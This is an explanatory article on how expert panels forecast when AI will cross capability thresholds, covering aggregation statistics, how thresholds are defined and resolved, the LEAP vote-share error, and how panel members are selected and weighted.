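# Expert panel forecasts of AI progress toward a threshold: asking, combining and publishing the disagreement

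## What an expert panel on AI progress reports

In an expert panel forecast of AI progress, an organiser asks selected people whether and when AI will reach a stated level of capability, called the threshold, and collects their answers as probabilities or dates. The threshold might be machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, or software that programs so well that an AI company would rather lose its engineers than its models. The organiser questions the panel in rounds, or waves, and usually announces the result as a single headline number, such as a 20 per cent chance by some date or an even chance by 2047.

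An accurate headline number can still mislead readers. Imagine two panels of ten experts, in which each expert gives a probability that AI will cross some threshold by a fixed date.

| | Divided panel | Agreeing panel |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (per cent) | 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 30, 50, 60, 80, 90 | 15, 16, 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 24, 25 |
| Median | 20 | 20 |
| Mean | 33.1 | 20 |
| Interquartile range | 3 to 60 | 18 to 22 |

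Either organiser could truthfully announce 20 per cent. That is close to what every member of the agreeing panel believes, but nobody on the divided panel believes it. The nearest answers there are 10 and 30 per cent. Five members put the chance at 10 per cent or less, and four think the event is at least as likely as not. A government deciding whether to prepare would want to know which panel the figure came from.

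### The basic statistics

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. With ten answers, the convention is to take the midpoint of the fifth and sixth, which for the divided panel is 20, halfway between 10 and 30. The mean is the ordinary average. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers. In the table, its lower end is the median of the five lowest answers and its upper end is the median of the five highest. Spreadsheets often interpolate instead, which would give the divided panel a range of 3.5 to 57.5. The choice of rule hardly matters with thousands of respondents, but with ten the organiser should state which one was used.

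Organisers like the median because one extreme answer has little effect on it. If the divided panel's 90 became 99.9, the median would stay at 20. But that stability depends on other answers being near the middle. If any one of the five lower experts on the divided panel misses a wave, the median of the remaining nine rises to 30, and if any one of the five higher experts does, it falls to 10. Either absence changes the headline number by half, although nobody has changed their mind. The agreeing panel's median stays at 20 whichever expert is absent.

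The mean is even more misleading when experts answer with years. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked several groups for the year by which they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, and let them pick any year up to 5000. The median answer was 2040, but a few very late answers raised the mean to 2081. Early answers couldn't offset them, because nobody can forecast a year that has already passed.

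Real experts' answers look much like those of the divided panel. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the answers that AI researchers gave in 2023 about when it would become feasible to automate all tasks or occupations. In his analysis, the median probability for 2048 is 20 per cent and the interquartile range is 1 to 60 per cent. This means a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 60 per cent or more.

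A probability can also be written as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Fifty per cent is odds of 1, and 90 per cent is odds of 9. Odds make differences near 0 and 100 per cent easier to see. Going from 50 to 59 per cent raises the odds from 1 to about 1.4, while going from 90 to 99 per cent, also nine points, raises them from 9 to 99. Near zero, 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent look alike on a chart of probabilities, but their odds differ about tenfold. Some pooling rules, the formulas that combine many probabilities into one, use odds for this reason.

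### Curves over years

Most organisers want to know when AI will cross the threshold as well as whether it will. An expert who gives 10 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2040 and 80 per cent by 2060 has supplied three points on a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that AI will have crossed the threshold by each year. The curve never falls, and it need not reach 100 per cent, because the expert may think that AI might never cross the threshold. Readers can use the curve to find the probability for a given year or the year for a given probability. A headline of "2040" for this expert would give only the year at which the curve reaches 50 per cent. It would leave out the 10 per cent chance of a crossing by 2030, which matters most to some readers.

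A panel's combined curve needs more careful reading than an individual's. In the 2023 survey that Adamczewski reworked, half of the respondents gave probabilities for three set years and the other half gave years for three set probabilities. As Adamczewski explains, the survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues (2025), who ran the survey, reported a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047 that unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task. So 2047 is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50 per cent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives 2047 as the "median estimate", but it isn't the median of the respondents' answers, and it doesn't show that half of them had their own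 even-chance year before then.

### Individual uncertainty and disagreement

Two experts each give a probability of 50 per cent. Two others give 5 per cent and 95 per cent. The median and the mean are 50 per cent for each pair.

The two experts who answered 50 agree completely, but each is as unsure as anyone can be about a yes-or-no question. This is individual uncertainty, which is how unsure one expert is, judging by that expert's own probabilities. The experts who answered 5 and 95 are each nearly certain, but they disagree, and one of them will be badly wrong. Disagreement is how much experts differ from one another, regardless of how unsure each one is.

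An organiser would probably gain little from having the two experts at 50 explain their forecasts to each other, because they both lack evidence about the world. But a conversation between the experts at 5 and 95 could reveal that one knows a fact the other doesn't, or that they read the question differently.

For a yes-or-no question the two quantities add up exactly. Write pᵢ for the probability that expert i gives, as a fraction, and m for the mean of all the experts' probabilities. Then:

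m(1 − m) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − m)²

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty in the averaged forecast. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is individual uncertainty, and the average of (pᵢ − m)² is disagreement. For the two experts at 50 per cent, the total is 0.25, all of it individual uncertainty. For the experts at 5 and 95 per cent, the total is also 0.25, made up of 0.0475 individual uncertainty and 0.2025 disagreement, so disagreement is about four fifths of the total. Disagreement is 48 per cent of the total on the divided panel and 0.6 per cent on the agreeing panel.

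That last figure doesn't mean the agreeing panel knows more. Each of its members is quite unsure, and they are all unsure to the same degree. They may have good evidence that the chance is near one in five, or they may all have read the same forecast last month, and their answers alone don't show which.

The sum also requires a probability from every expert. An organiser who collects only a single year from each person learns how much the experts differ, but not how unsure each of them is.

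### Four exercises

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, inviting researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to the group's methods *FAQ*, it contacted around 20,000 people in 2023 and 2,778 answered, up from 738 in 2022, when it drew on two venues instead of six. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey, which was smaller than the 2023 one. The group publishes combined curves and medians for many milestones.

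Some percentages from surveys of AI researchers measure views about policy rather than forecasts. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November 2026 on a survey in which more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That figure is a share of respondents, so it can't go on the same chart as a median probability.

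The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. It also surveys about 60 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts but not necessarily any special knowledge of AI, and about 1,400 members of the public. The Institute describes the panel as monthly, but it held nine survey waves in its first year. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth, which opened on 19 May 2026, eight days after the eighth closed. For each wave, the Institute publishes group medians, the details of the questions and an analysis of the panelists' written reasons.

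In the eighth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The range from 2039 to 2065 describes a typical expert's own uncertainty, not the interquartile range across experts, whose median years could lie much closer together or much further apart. The 2050 median also assumes that the panel does reach agreement before 2100. If the two medians are treated as one person's answers, the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is 80 per cent of 50 per cent, or 40 per cent, and it reaches 50 per cent some years later.

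Frontier Watch's Singularity Index is newer and much smaller. Caruso (2026), in *Frontier Watch*, describes a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how much of the distance to superintelligence AI has covered, with 1 as the threshold. Respondents score the frontier separately. Frontier Watch plans to publish the median and spread after each wave, but no individual scores, and it will publish nothing until at least ten qualified people have answered. There is no fixed timetable. In July 2026 Caruso was still assembling the first full wave and called the public figure preliminary. He also disclosed that the index belongs to a commercial product with a paid tier. A score of 0.2 would mean that the median respondent puts AI a fifth of the way to superintelligence, not that anything has a 20 per cent chance of happening. A respondent could give that score and expect the remaining distance to take three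 years or thirty.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes forecasts by its own researchers rather than surveying outsiders. Each researcher's personal forecast appears under their name, next to the output of a model the group built. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) announced a tentative plan to publish these forecasts every quarter. It also reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", the programming threshold mentioned at the start, had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. The August instalment, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), shortened the group's timelines a little further.

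The next update, on 10 November, brought a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and four colleagues (2026) each now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Because the forecasts carry names, a reader can follow one person's view from one update to the next, which a published median doesn't allow. But the six work from a common model, and they write that the biggest single influence on the change was one report, by the AI evaluation group METR. Their agreement on 2027 is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be. They disagree more about when AI will be able to automate all white-collar work, with probabilities from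 35 to 65 per cent that it will happen before 2028.

The organiser of a panel must first word the threshold and the rule for judging whether AI has crossed it, then choose the experts and the form in which they give their probabilities. Next, the organiser decides whether to ask about the threshold directly or build the headline number from smaller questions that the panel answers each quarter, and picks a pooling rule. The remaining decisions are whether to publish one figure or the spread, and how to check the forecasts against events while keeping the survey waves comparable. The organiser should make all of these decisions before the first answers arrive, because picking a pooling rule after seeing the divided panel's answers would also mean choosing whether to announce 20 or 33 per cent.

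## Defining the threshold and how it will be judged

An organiser can ask experts how likely AI is to cross a threshold by a fixed date, by what year the probability of crossing it reaches a given level, or how much of the distance to the threshold AI has already covered. Only answers to the first two questions can be judged against later events.

Suppose an expert gives a 20 per cent chance that AI will cross the threshold by the end of 2030. In January 2031 the organiser squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a crossing as 1 and no crossing as 0. The expert's penalty is 0.64 if AI has crossed and 0.04 if it hasn't. This penalty is called the Brier score. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first report on LEAP, adopts it for the panel's probability questions.

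The organiser can also score a forecast of the year, by how many years it was off. If an expert gave AI an even chance of crossing the threshold by 2040 and it crosses in 2035, the forecast was off by five years. But the organiser may have to wait decades for that score, because the question stays open until AI crosses the threshold, whereas the question about 2030 closes on time whether or not AI has crossed.

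Frontier Watch's Singularity Index asks respondents about distance. Their scores give no probability, because they leave open how long the remaining distance will take. Nobody could grade the scores afterwards, because even the arrival of superintelligence wouldn't settle which measure of distance respondents should have used. Suppose AI reaches superintelligence in 2036. If distance means years since Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, AI had covered 76 of the 86 years by 2026, and the right score was 0.88. If it means the share of occupations in which machines had overtaken people, the right score might have been 0.1.

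Caruso acknowledges that the end point is "not crisply operationalized", and he doesn't present the score as a dated prediction. In the same post he criticises AI companies' announcements because a real forecast needs a checkable definition and a date, but his index has neither. The missing definition also makes the spread he plans to publish harder to interpret. Two respondents who answer 0.2 and 0.6 may agree about everything AI can do and differ only in what they mean by superintelligence.

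A question that nobody can score may still be worth asking if the organiser is open about that. In LEAP's first wave, panelists gave probabilities for how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale from the impact of a leading brand of windshield wipers to that of the rise of humans. The organisers told them that nobody would ever resolve the question, because it was inherently subjective, and offered ten $200 prizes for the best explanations instead.

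### Tasks and occupations

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, two descriptions of complete automation produced dates 69 years apart. The survey put the date for an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task at 2047, and the date for an even chance of machines being able to take over every occupation at 2116 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Since occupations consist of tasks, the date for occupations ought to be no later than the date for tasks.

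Both forecasts are now out of date, and they were already changing quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date for full automation of labour to its requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey asked in both cases when automation would become feasible, although the phrase does naturally suggest deployment. Some respondents may still have read deployment into the word "occupation". Others may have pictured an occupation as a whole job, including its responsibilities and difficult customers, and "tasks" as a list that machines could complete one item at a time.

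Adamczewski recommends combining the answers to the two questions. That makes sense if both questions describe the same event and the gap between the answers is noise from the wording. If respondents had two different events in mind, the combined curve is a forecast of neither. Publishing the two curves side by side avoids having to decide which is the case.

The divided panel, whose answers run from 1 to 90 per cent, could have the same problem. Suppose its organiser had asked about "AI that can do all human work". The five experts at 10 per cent or less might have been thinking of nurses and plumbers, and the five at 30 per cent or more of desk work. The panel would then look deeply split about AI when its members had only answered different questions. LEAP's organisers had this problem in their third wave, when they asked how much of their lesson time American schoolchildren would spend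 with AI teaching tools. Forecasters read the question in opposing ways, and the organisers dropped it from the analysis.

Better wording won't make every panel agree, though. According to the same review of the field, people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. An organiser needs a precise definition partly so that readers can tell this disagreement apart from confusion about what the threshold means.

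### LEAP's definition, clause by clause

For LEAP's eighth wave, in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) by a set of conditions that a single AI system must meet:

- The system must be commercially available. A stronger model that a company keeps for its own use doesn't count, so AI could have the required abilities for some time before it crosses the threshold.
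- It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, meaning someone better than nine in ten people in the occupation, by the standards of 2025. Fixing the year stops the bar from rising as professionals themselves get better by using AI.
- It must do this in every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors. One stubborn occupation is enough to keep the answer at no.
- Within each occupation, it must win on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The remaining tenth may still need a person. This wording leaves open whether to count tasks by number, by hours or by value, and the choice could matter a good deal in a job like law.
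- Running it must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The 2023 survey required machines to be cheaper than workers. A system could therefore meet LEAP's definition and still be too expensive to replace anyone.

A footnote in the Institute's post on the results gives a different definition, the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top human performance is a higher bar than the 90th percentile. "Vast majority" is vaguer than 90 per cent, and it would let a system fail completely in a few occupations. The footnote also has no cost limit. The post attaches the conditions in its body to the AGI forecasts, but anyone who quotes the panel's dates should check the full question on LEAP's website.

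The panelists are forecasting when more than half of the panel will vote that AGI exists, not when AI will meet the definition. An expert who expects AI to meet every clause in 2035, but expects colleagues to argue about it until 2040, should answer 2040.

### Who decides that AI has crossed

The alternatives to a vote are a benchmark and an outside judge. LEAP's question about FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, shows how detailed the rules for a benchmark must be. Panelists forecast the highest score by given dates, with Epoch AI, the benchmark's developer, as the source. Murphy and colleagues also had to plan for problems with the benchmark. If Epoch AI changes the existing problems, the Institute will pay for a test on the original ones. If models have seen the answers in training, the Institute may adjust or disqualify the result. If developers stop reporting scores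 because the benchmark has become too easy, at least three experts from outside the panel will help to decide the outcome.

With those rules in place, people who disagree about other questions in AI can still agree on whether a model scored 75 per cent. But nobody has a benchmark for outperforming professionals in every non-physical occupation. In addition, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models score so highly that the test no longer separates them. If a panel defines its threshold by a benchmark, by the time AI crosses that threshold, people may no longer think the benchmark measures what they cared about.

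A vote can cover a threshold of any breadth, and the organiser already has a panel to vote. But the voters are also the forecasters, so an expert who has said for years that AGI is far off has a reason to keep voting that it hasn't arrived. LEAP plans to counter this with a scoring method that rewards honest answers by comparing each panelist's answers with those of the others, but in late 2025 the Institute was still running experiments to choose one.

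The panel's membership will also change. For a question that the panel will settle in December 2030, LEAP promises to recruit a substitute panel if necessary, with 40 per cent computer scientists, 35 per cent policy experts, 15 per cent people from industry and 10 per cent economists. That is workable over five years, but a panelist who was 40 in 2026 would be 114 in 2100. Anyone forecasting an AGI vote that late is forecasting the opinions of people who may not have been born yet.

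Outside judges have no forecasts to defend if the organiser picks people who haven't published any. But there are usually few of them, and the organiser who appoints them may have a view. They still seem the best choice for a broad threshold, provided the organiser announces beforehand how it will pick them and what evidence they will see. The panel can vote too, and a gap between the two verdicts would be interesting. If a threshold is narrow enough to have a good benchmark, the benchmark is better than either outside judges or a panel vote.

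### How LEAP turned vote shares into probabilities

The vote that LEAP has scheduled for December 2030 led to a mistake in its first report. The organisers described three levels of AI capability for the end of 2030. Under "slow progress", AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves hard research problems. Under "moderate progress", it is an effective collaborator and can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days. Under "rapid progress", it can surpass the best human workers, write a prize-worthy novel and shrink years of research to months or less. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match.

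The average expert predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would pick the rapid scenario and 28 per cent would pick the slow one. In their report, published on 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrongly described these figures as the chances the average expert gave to each scenario.

Four days later, Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, pointed out that the report had presented shares of the panel as probabilities. On 17 November, Connacher Murphy agreed to make clear that the figures referred to the best match among three scenarios, but he defended calling them probabilities because the question relied on a crowd's judgement to settle the outcome. Bouchard replied that if a forecaster is confident Joe Biden will win 55 per cent of the vote, Biden's chance of winning the election is far higher than 55 per cent.

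titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, untangled three questions that the report had run together. The main text read as if panelists had given the probability of rapid progress. A footnote described the probability that the panel would choose "rapid". The survey itself asked what share of the panel would do so. After discussions with titotal, the Institute changed the report, and by 2 December it stated that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

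Some arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Let p be an expert's probability that progress will be rapid. Let a be the share of the panel that the expert expects to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b the share expected to choose it if progress isn't. The expert's average prediction for the share, s, is then:

s = pa + (1 − p)b

Here are three invented experts with very different views about AI.

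| | Probability of rapid progress (p) | Share choosing "rapid" if it is (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't (b) | Predicted share (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who expects a gullible panel | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Expert who expects a perfect panel | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Expert who expects a stubborn panel | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

They all answer 23 per cent, even though one thinks rapid progress is eight times as likely as another does. A reader would need a and b to recover p, which equals (s − b)/(a − b), but LEAP didn't ask for either.

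The share is sure to match the probability when the expert expects the whole panel to recognise the truth. Bouchard's example, meant to show how odd the question was, comes close to this. Asked what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again, an expert knows that the answer will be close to either 0 or 100. Bouchard argued that an expert who sees a 51 per cent chance of an eruption should therefore answer 100. That is the best answer if the organiser's penalty is the size of the miss. If the penalty is the square of the miss, the best answer is the average, 51, which matches the probability.

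LEAP scores such answers by the squared error. titotal gave the example of an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23 per cent chance, and who expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90 per cent of the time if it happens and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. If the 90 and 20 per cent are treated as shares of the panel, the expert should answer 36 per cent under LEAP's rule, or 20 per cent if the penalty were the size of the error, instead of the 23 per cent they believe. Few panelists probably did this calculation, since the question came with three and a half pages of text and the median expert spent 44 minutes on a whole survey.

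The corrected sentence accurately describes the question, but panelists may not have answered it as written. One superforecaster, David Mathers, wrote that he had misread the question, and he is unlikely to have been the only one. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, which is what most readers wanted to know. The 23 per cent figure combines their answers with the rest in unknown proportions, and nobody can now separate them.

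Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, defended the question's design. He and Murphy argued that the Institute can score a prediction about a vote, whereas nobody can objectively score a private opinion about which scenario came true. He also thought it useful to ask a stubborn panelist, who will say "rapid" whatever happens, what the others will say. titotal accepted the need for scoring but replied that a single number can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel, as the table shows. Karger also said the criticism had no large effect on the report's five main findings, which titotal didn't dispute. The criticism did affect the figure that came closest to a public forecast of whether AI would transform the world by 2030.

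titotal's proposed repair is cheap. The organiser asks each panelist directly for the probability of each scenario, then for the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and perhaps for the share that would recognise rapid progress if it came. LEAP's 2026 question on AGI is already an improvement on the 2025 one, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. That is an event with a yes-or-no outcome, so the answers are probabilities, though of a vote.

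### "Slow progress" as the lowest option

Bouchard's original complaint was that the lowest scenario should have been stagnation or modest, incremental gains. Instead it was "slow progress", which included AI that can do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. A panelist who expected AI to stall had no option to choose. Bouchard also suspected anchoring, because calling this much progress "slow" might have pushed panelists towards expecting more.

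Murphy replied that panelists were to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He said the organisers had designed the question for the middle of the range; other questions in the survey covered more extreme outcomes. He added that some people held the opposite view to Bouchard's, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The organisers had tested versions with a section on current capabilities, but longer questions tire respondents and make their answers worse.

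Bouchard's view of AI has held up less well than the criticism of the question. In a comment under titotal's article, Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1 per cent. Whether robots will reach the capabilities in that scenario is still uncertain. But in May 2026 METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model completing software tasks of about three hours with 80 per cent reliability, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted in its report on the eighth wave. After that result, AI completing half of all eight-hour jobs no longer looked like a remote possibility.

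The scale is flawed because it has no option below "slow". A panelist who expects no progress and one who expects exactly the slow scenario give the same answer, so readers can't tell how many there were of each. A fourth option, "less than slow", would have fixed this by adding one line. It is harder to say whether the labels also pulled answers upwards. To find out, the organisers would have to give versions with different labels to randomly chosen halves of the panel.

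### A test for a usable threshold

Before sending out a question, an organiser can check whether two strangers reading it would agree on what counts as reaching the threshold, when the question closes, what evidence will settle it and who will decide. Below, these checks are applied to two published thresholds.

| | Automated Coder | "AGI 2027" |
|---|---|---|
| What counts? | AI that a company would give up its human programmers to keep | No definition |
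| When does it close? | Forecasts give a probability for each year | Some time in 2027 |
| What evidence will settle it? | Mostly facts inside AI companies | None specified |
| Who decides? | So far, the forecasters have graded their own work | The report's authors |

The Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's programming threshold, is clearly defined, but the definition depends on a choice between programmers and models that no company will have to make, because companies can keep both. A judge would have to estimate which a company would prefer, using evidence that is hard to see from outside. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the forecasters checked an earlier scenario and had to revise their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up AI research at the start of the period. They were also very unsure how much computing power the largest training runs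 had used. An organiser who borrowed this threshold could make it easier to judge by asking research managers at several named companies which they would keep, and fixing in advance how many must choose the models.

The last of nine forecasts in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027". *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that the report grades its predictions each year, and the tally since 2018 is 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. One of the misses shows how a defined threshold helps in grading a forecast. The 2025 report predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5 per cent of its online sales from AI agents. Agents did start shopping, but no retailer was shown to have reached 5 per cent, so the report graded the prediction a miss.

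Nothing comparable could happen to "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean analysis of the nine forecasts, rates it the only one that nobody can grade, because in a year some people will say that AGI has arrived, others will say it hasn't, and neither group will be able to prove the other wrong. Lee also gives the best excuse for leaving AGI undefined, which is that people disagree about what it means and whoever picks a definition largely picks the answer, so leaving it blank might be more honest. That would be a good reason to publish several definitions with a probability for each, but it does little to justify a forecast with no definition, especially from a publication whose own rule, on its page about past predictions, is that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast".

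The date is also unclear. The report appears each October and grades the previous year's forecasts, so it may have to grade this one with almost three months of 2027 left. In 2026, it gave only a partial hit to a forecast about data centres and the American elections because the voting was still a month away. The report could still make "AGI 2027" gradable by adopting a definition and a closing date now. Either LEAP's conditions or the Automated Coder would do, but the choice would have to be made before it is known which of the two AI has met.

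## Choosing the experts and asking for their probabilities

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees by what year they thought there was an even chance of AGI. The median was 2033 among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers. A few months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 in LEAP's eighth wave, on the assumption that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Even the latest year given by any of the 59, 2045, was earlier than the LEAP median.

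Some of the gap comes from the wording. The summit's organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work but requires success in every other occupation, and its experts were forecasting their colleagues' votes. Several summit attendees wrote that including physical jobs had made their forecasts later, in one case by one to three years, so a question about desk work alone might have widened the gap. Nobody has put both questions to the same people, but wording seems unlikely to explain all 17 years.

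Most of the rest probably comes from who attended. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 has little reason to build a career on preventing an AI catastrophe, and people who worry mainly about the harms of present-day AI seldom go to summits on human extinction. Critics also complained that most attendees came from one group of like-minded organisations, and that some had read widely shared memos before they answered. One of the organisers replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos.

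The attendees also gave high estimates of risk, with a median probability of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that in a 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 6 per cent among experts in various fields and 1 per cent among superforecasters. The comparison is rough because disempowerment is a much broader category than extinction.

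The 59 could still be right. They may have started worrying about AI because they saw earlier than others where it was going. But their median is a forecast by people who already thought the subject urgent, so a headline shouldn't present it as what "experts" believe.

### What each rule of entry does

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has the simplest rule for choosing experts. In 2023, Grace and colleagues invited people who had published peer-reviewed research in the previous year at any of six leading AI venues. Outsiders can check this rule, and it prevents the organiser from picking people for their opinions. But it also admits people whose only relevant work is a paper on image compression. The respondents had spent a median of five years in their area of AI, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these respondents are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting it.

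The make-up of even a pool this broad affects the result. Respondents who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected machines that could do every task to arrive 11 years sooner than other respondents did. If conferences accept more papers from researchers educated in Asia next year, the survey's combined date could move earlier without anyone changing their mind. However, widening the pool from two venues to six had no notable effect on opinion.

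LEAP's organisers recruited from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, and gave the four groups equal weight. There is no correct split, so equal weights are as defensible as any others. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the professions, rarely statistically significant, so the choice of weights mattered little. The organisers also let invited people recommend others, which led to 172 further invitations. Referrals are an easy way to find qualified people, but those people are likely to think like whoever recommended them.

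Frontier Watch excludes employees of the AI companies it assesses. Q16 PBC, the public benefit corporation behind it, argues that the heads of those companies have a clear conflict of interest. But the rule also excludes engineers who have used models that nobody else has seen, and it covers only one kind of interest. Q16 advertised for volunteers on a forum for effective altruists, whose movement seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI. Its post opened by addressing people interested in AI safety. A panel recruited that way could resemble the summit's attendees, even with no company employees.

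Superforecasters are chosen for their past accuracy, which an organiser can measure. Most of those on LEAP finished in the top 2 per cent of a geopolitical forecasting tournament in at least one year. They also spent a median of 90 minutes on each of LEAP's first three surveys, compared with 44 for the experts and 29 for members of the public. But their records come from questions that closed within about two years, and their skill at forecasting a threshold decades away is still largely untested.

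Experts and superforecasters can also differ in which communities they belong to, and this can affect a comparison between them. In the 2022 tournament, about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51 per cent among experts and 19 per cent among superforecasters. The experts who stayed for months of debate about existential risk were probably unusual among experts, so some of the gap between the groups may have little to do with expertise.

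An organiser who wants a number that outsiders will accept should choose experts by a broad, checkable rule, publish the rule before inviting anybody, and report the main groups' answers separately. The panel should include safety specialists and company staff, but not consist only of them.

### Panel size and the people who don't answer

Suppose the divided and agreeing panels are each a random draw of ten experts from a large profession. The typical error in a panel's mean, as an estimate of the profession's mean, is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of experts. That is about 11 points for the divided panel (34 divided by 3.2) and 1 point for the agreeing panel. The divided panel would need more than a thousand members to match the agreeing panel's precision, so an organiser needs some idea of how much the experts disagree to choose a sensible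 panel size.

A larger panel gives a better estimate of what the profession thinks, but it doesn't make the profession's forecasts more similar or more accurate. Grace and colleagues point out that the confidence band around their 2023 curve was narrower because they had more respondents, not because researchers' forecasts had converged. The total number of respondents also overstates how many people answered each question. Of the 2,778 people in that survey, 1,714 contributed to the forecast about every task and 774 to the one about every occupation. Each of the 39 narrower tasks got about 250 estimates.

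Surveying more people doesn't fix non-response either. About one in seven of the researchers contacted for the 2023 survey answered. LEAP's response rate varied by profession. On its expanded recruitment list, 96 of the 881 policy specialists took part, but only 57 of the 1,640 people from industry. Murphy and colleagues compared those who answered LEAP's first wave with those on the original list. People with ties to effective altruism, broadly defined, made up 14 per cent of the list and 28 per cent of the respondents, while the share of staff from the top AI companies fell from 18 to 8 per cent.

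The organisers corrected for this by reweighting, giving less weight to each answer from an over-represented group and more to each answer from an under-represented one. In an invented example, people with ties to effective altruism give an average probability of 40 per cent and everybody else averages 20 per cent. If the first group makes up 28 per cent of the panel, the panel's mean is 25.6 per cent. Cutting that group's weight to 14 per cent lowers the mean to 22.8 per cent.

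Reweighting did not meaningfully change LEAP's results, which is good evidence that the surplus of effective altruists wasn't driving them. It is weaker evidence about the company staff, because reweighting assumes that those who answered think like those who didn't. Engineers who are too busy building the next model to fill in a survey may well disagree with the colleagues who replied about how soon it will arrive, and reweighting can't correct for that.

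### Payment, interests and anonymity

Q16's panelists are volunteers who give perhaps a few hours a quarter. The earlier surveys of AI researchers paid people for taking part, regardless of their answers. LEAP ties its rewards to accuracy, using scoring rules under which forecasters do best by giving their honest probabilities. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which payments of this kind improved forecasts. Such payments work only for questions that close soon, because a bonus for being right about 2040 won't make anyone think harder in 2026.

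Company employees may own shares whose value depends on people believing that AGI is near. Safety researchers depend on donors who take the danger seriously, and a professor who has called AGI a fantasy for twenty years has a reputation to protect. Excluding everyone with an interest in the forecast would leave few experts. It is better to ask each panelist to declare employers, funders, shareholdings and past public forecasts, and to check whether leaving out any one group changes the headline number.

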